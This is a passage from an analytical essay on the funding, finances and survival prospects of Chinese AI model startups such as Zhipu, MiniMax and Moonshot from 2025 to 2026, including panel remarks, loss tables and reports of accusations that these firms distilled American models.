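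Lin answered that it depends on the team. He said the most valuable problems are the rare ones that a person has searched everywhere to solve, and that a startup that builds products better than the model companies should go ahead. Otherwise the model companies have an advantage, because they can fix a weakness by retraining the model.

Li pressed him on whether model companies already had the computing power and data to move quickly on rare problems too. The question suggests that Li doubted the startups' chances, though a moderator may also raise an objection just to get a fuller answer. Lin agreed that they did. He said reinforcement learning had made such problems much easier to fix, since a little training on users' requests could now do what used to require a lot of carefully labelled data.

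Tang saw the same danger for companies that build agents. If an agent solves a valuable problem with a simple call to someone's model, the model's owner may build that ability into the next version. He thought a startup might have about six months to meet a real need before this happened, and would then have to keep improving. His warning applies directly to 01.AI, and also to Zhipu and Moonshot wherever a larger lab offers the same agent.

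### Tang's warning about the United States

Tang was less optimistic about Chinese models in general. In his talk before the panel, he said that the gap with the United States might still be widening, even though recent open releases had led some people to think China had overtaken it. Most American models are closed, so a comparison of open models leaves out much of what the American labs can do. The Geopolitechs account has a milder version, that the gap "may not have narrowed".

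The warning is more believable because Zhipu had listed on the Hong Kong exchange only days earlier, which gave its founder every reason to sound confident. But it also supported the case he made on the panel for more government help. Lin's comparison of computing power is another reason to take the warning seriously. He thought the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China, and said American labs spent a huge share of theirs on research into the next generation of models, while Qwen used most of its own to serve existing customers. A startup with fewer chips than Alibaba also has to choose between research and serving customers, with less computing power for both.

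Li then asked the panellists how likely a Chinese team was to lead the world in AI in three to five years. Yao thought the probability was quite high. Lin said 20 percent when Li pressed him for a number, and called even that optimistic. Li gave no figure himself, but he had said earlier that he shared Tang's optimism about a new training method arriving in 2026. He reasoned that computing power at each leading model company was growing about tenfold a year, so researchers could run more experiments, one of which might bring a breakthrough.

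## Funding and survival after DeepSeek, compared with Li's expectations

In the dated statements available in writing, Li does not say which of the six startups would last, merge or give up, though he may have done so in his many hours of podcasts. The closest he comes is a few remarks about how many strong labs China should have and how much time researchers need.

### What Li said about the field

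The first remark is linked to Li only because it comes from a discussion he hosted on 26 January 2025. According to Shixiang's summary, somebody there said that "China needs several leading AI labs" to look for something that could beat OpenAI. Somebody also expected models to start diverging that year. The remark about labs doesn't predict that several will survive, but at least one participant thought labs other than DeepSeek still had a purpose.

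In December 2025, Li advised holding a basket of AI companies, but he was talking about the industry in general and did not apply the advice to the six startups.

On the AGI-Next panel in January 2026, after the speakers had described their different bets, Li said everyone seemed to be "playing to their strengths", according to Geopolitechs' transcript. He ended by asking for young researchers to be given more compute and three to five years of patience, hoping that China would then have its own Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI. A startup that has to raise money every year or so would struggle to promise its researchers five years of patience.

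Li thus seems to have hoped that several labs would survive by specialising, with investors who were willing to wait.

### 01.AI and Baichuan withdraw

The case for funding six similar labs depended on a strong Chinese model being rare and valuable, but in January 2025 DeepSeek released one, R1, for free. 陳, writing for the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網, relays a Chinese business outlet's account of the following months. Moonshot's k1.5 and StepFun's Step R-mini came out at about the same time as R1 and were close to OpenAI's o1 in many respects, but DeepSeek got nearly all the attention. Four of the six startups had announced no new funding for more than half a year.

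One critic, whom Zhang (2025) quotes at the news site TMTPost, called many of the AI "unicorns" (private companies worth over $1 billion) "unipigs" because they raised a lot of money but struggled to earn lasting revenue. DeepSeek had not solved that problem either. Osawa pointed out in *DeepSeek's Success Contrasts With China AI Startups' Struggles* that DeepSeek's technical success did not mean China's AI industry had learned how to make money.

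01.AI was the first to pull back. TechNode (2025) reported that its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, announced in January 2025 that it would stop pretraining trillion-parameter models and build smaller, faster ones that it could sell. 陳 adds that the company cut its pretraining and infrastructure teams, that some of the staff joined Alibaba, and that 01.AI set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba's cloud business. The people in charge of model training and the developer platform also left. The arrangement with Alibaba was close to a partial merger, although 01.AI kept its name and its founder.

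Baichuan had already chosen to focus on medicine in 2024, and it launched an "AI paediatrician" in early 2025. By then, the co-founder who ran its commercial side had left.

These dates weaken the claim that R1 drove both companies out. Baichuan changed course before R1 existed, and 01.AI made its announcement in the same month as the release. According to 陳, people in the industry already thought that two of the six had fallen behind in 2024. DeepSeek probably made it harder for either company to reverse its decision, because investors could now compare anything a struggling lab trained with a free model.

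The other four kept training large models. MiniMax had released its first open-weight model on 15 January 2025, just before R1. Its founder, Yan Junjie, told the Chinese outlet LatePost that if he could start again, he would release open models from the first day.

### Listings and private rounds

Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 and MiniMax on 9 January, almost a year after R1. Zhipu was the first listed company in the world whose main business was general-purpose foundation models, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026). A listing lets a company sell new shares to the public and its early backers cash out, but it also requires the company to publish accounts. StepFun stayed private and raised more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million).

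Moonshot raised money several times in 2026, at rising valuations. Press reports in May said it was seeking $2 billion at a valuation of $20 billion. That month it secured more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the telecoms operator China Mobile, as China Money Network (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise*. A source cited on 22 July in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO* (Jiang, 2026) said the company was closing another round at $30 billion. By early September investors were valuing it at $50 billion, and it had filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing, hoping to raise $3 billion. To qualify, it had to move its legal home from offshore to mainland China. In October, *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) reported that the company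 planned to list in the first quarter of 2027.

Moonshot's annualized recurring revenue reached $300 million in June, according to *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Investors valued the company at $30 billion in July, 100 times that revenue.

China Money Network puts Zhipu's market value at $66 billion in early September, between Moonshot's $50 billion and DeepSeek's roughly $74 billion. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a full year, comes to roughly $270 million, so the company was valued at nearly 250 times revenue. That valuation makes sense only if revenue keeps growing very fast for years.

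Money on this scale can pay for the research time Li asked for, but it doesn't guarantee that investors will be patient. DeepSeek's first outside investors reportedly agreed to leave their money in for five years, whereas Zhipu's public shareholders can sell their shares the same day they buy them.

### Revenue and losses

In 2025 MiniMax had revenue of $79 million and an adjusted loss of $250 million, or about $3.20 per dollar of revenue. Zhipu had revenue of 724 million yuan and a loss of 4.7 billion yuan, or about 6.50 yuan per yuan of revenue. Zhipu's ratio is about twice MiniMax's, but the two are not directly comparable because Zhipu's figure is a total loss and MiniMax's is an adjusted one.

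A total loss includes everything accounting rules require. An adjusted loss leaves out items management considers separate from the ordinary business. For a newly listed technology company, these are usually shares given to staff, the cost of the listing, and changes in the book value of the preferred shares held by venture investors.

Preferred shares can make a company report larger losses as its valuation rises. Accounting rules often treat them as debt, because the investors may have a right to their money back. If investors pay $100 million for preferred shares and a later funding round implies that those shares are worth $300 million, the company's debt on paper rises by $200 million. It records a $200 million loss, although no cash has left the company. When the company lists, the preferred shares normally become ordinary shares and these paper losses stop.

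The accounts for the first half of 2026 allow a fairer comparison because 北京商报's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026) gives adjusted losses for both companies. It also gives growth rates, which can be used to calculate the losses for the first half of 2025.

| Company and period | Revenue | Adjusted loss | Loss per unit of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | about 1.75 billion yuan | 9.2 |
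| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan | 1.96 billion yuan | 2.1 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2025 | $30 million | about $139 million | 4.6 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | $293 million | 2.5 |

On the same measure, Zhipu lost slightly less per unit of revenue than MiniMax in 2026. Both companies' ratios had improved a great deal, but only because revenue grew faster than losses.

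The results looked better in the headlines, which used total losses rather than adjusted losses. Yicai Global's *MiniMax’s Shares Rise After Chinese AI Firm Narrows Loss, Grows Revenue* (2026) reported that MiniMax's total net loss had shrunk by 11 percent to $358 million. Its adjusted loss had more than doubled. The gap between the two measures fell from about $260 million to about $65 million, presumably because the preferred shares disappeared when MiniMax listed. Zhipu's total loss also shrank, as Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) reported, while its adjusted loss grew by 12 percent.

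Adding the adjusted loss to revenue gives a rough figure for each company's costs. Between the two half-years, Zhipu's costs rose by about 975 million yuan and its revenue by about 763 million, or about 1.30 yuan of extra costs for each extra yuan of revenue. MiniMax's costs rose by about $2.80 for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that money went on training new models, which doesn't automatically cost more as sales rise. If revenue keeps growing at this rate, Zhipu looks closer than MiniMax to covering its costs.

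The two companies' sources of revenue also became more alike. In the first half of 2025, Zhipu earned 85 percent of its revenue from models installed on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5 percent came from its cloud service, which developers access through an application programming interface (API) and pay for by the token. At MiniMax, the comparable business grew from 30 to 63 percent of revenue, while consumer products such as Hailuo fell from 70 to 37 percent.

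Zhipu and MiniMax fit poorly with the idea that each lab would survive by doing something different. Zhipu started with institutional customers and MiniMax with people chatting to fictional characters, but both now earn most of their money by selling access to their models to developers and businesses. They may still specialise in the kinds of work their models do best, but they compete for many of the same customers.

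北京商报 quotes two sceptics about that business. Li Di, founder of the AI company Nextie, said it returned to the familiar logic of cloud computing. An app can serve its ten-millionth user at almost no extra cost, but a model uses chips and electricity for every token. Wang Chao, founder of a think tank, said API income depends almost entirely on the model's quality, which makes the business transparent but fiercely competitive.

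MiniMax's latest figures are more encouraging. Yan said annualized recurring revenue passed $800 million in August 2026, or about $67 million a month. Revenue in the second quarter had averaged roughly $25 million a month. Growth that fast could change the ratios in the table within a year, if customers stay and costs don't grow as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the summer of 2026

In June 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that attracted attention for its cybersecurity capabilities, according to the Japanese research institute 大和総研 (2026). On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion parameters and was reportedly the world's largest open-weight model. Zhipu's shares fell nearly 30 percent.

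Moonshot did not hold the lead for long. On 31 July DeepSeek released V4-Flash, a cheap model with improved coding and agent skills, and Alibaba followed with Qwen3.8-Max in August. Within about three months, four Chinese companies each released a model that attracted wide attention.

The fall in Zhipu's shares fits Wang's description of the business. A developer who pays by the token can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, so a rival's release can threaten revenue almost at once. But a share price is a poor measure of a company's technology, especially when investors are paying hundreds of times revenue. At such valuations, a modest cut in expected growth can cause a large fall in the price. In early September, Zhipu's market value was still higher than the valuation private investors gave Moonshot.

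Moonshot also had trouble meeting demand for K3. 大和総研 cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei on 20 July, four days after the release, that Moonshot had stopped accepting new users because it lacked computing power. By September, Moonshot was discussing revenue-sharing deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would run K3 in their own data centres. Such deals would let Moonshot earn money from customers it can't serve itself, whereas makers of open models often get nothing when other firms host their models.

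By late November Zhipu had reached GLM-5.4 and Moonshot had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro. Willison gives K3.1 Pro's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro performed roughly as well as Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot could evidently charge as much as at least one American competitor, so it was not surviving only by being cheap.

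These months support Li's advice to hold a basket. An investor with shares in both Zhipu and Moonshot would have lost on one and gained on the other in July. But few people could hold both, because Moonshot was still private.

### Kai-Fu Lee's forecast

Lee predicted which Chinese models would survive, something Li avoided doing. In March 2025 he told Bloomberg Television that he expected only three to last, those of DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance (*AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout*, Bloomberg, 2025). His list excluded all six startups, including his own. He also said that investors in China and the United States were moving from expensive foundation models to applications and infrastructure, according to TechNode.

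Lee knew the costs of pretraining better than most commentators, since he had recently given it up. He also had an interest in believing that others would have to do the same. If independent labs could not survive, 01.AI had been sensible to stop pretraining early and right to build services on other companies' models instead.

By late 2026 the forecast looked too narrow. Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax were all releasing strong models, and investors had put billions of dollars into them. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter. They came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, of which only DeepSeek was on Lee's list.

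That ranking leaves out most use of ByteDance's Doubao, which happens in its own app rather than through OpenRouter, and Alibaba's direct sales to companies through its own cloud. Lee was talking about who would eventually dominate China, and he gave no date. His reasoning has also held up better than his list. Tencent and Xiaomi can fund their models with money from their other businesses, as DeepSeek did for years with its parent's trading profits. MiniMax and Zhipu depend on investors to cover their losses, and if those investors lose interest, Lee could still prove mostly right.

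So far, the January 2025 remark about needing several labs fits the outcome better than Lee's list does. But it would also have fitted many other outcomes, including one in which all the leading labs belonged to large companies.

### The distillation accusations

American companies and officials say some of this success came from copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to distill its Claude models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

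Three US security agencies followed on 8 September, accusing six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

The reported Chinese replies came before the agencies' accusation. Fortune reported in July that Beijing called such claims "groundless". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with American officials in July. That defense suggests there would be little wrong with the practice even if the charge were true.

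The dispute is a commercial risk for Moonshot as well as a diplomatic one. The company is preparing to go public, and the cloud companies it wants as partners are American. They might hesitate to host its models because US security agencies have accused Moonshot by name.

The more distillation has helped the startups, the more they would lose without access to American models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Moonshot's own tests of K3.1 Pro are accurate, the company has probably done much more than copy, and tighter controls would slow it down but not put it out of business.
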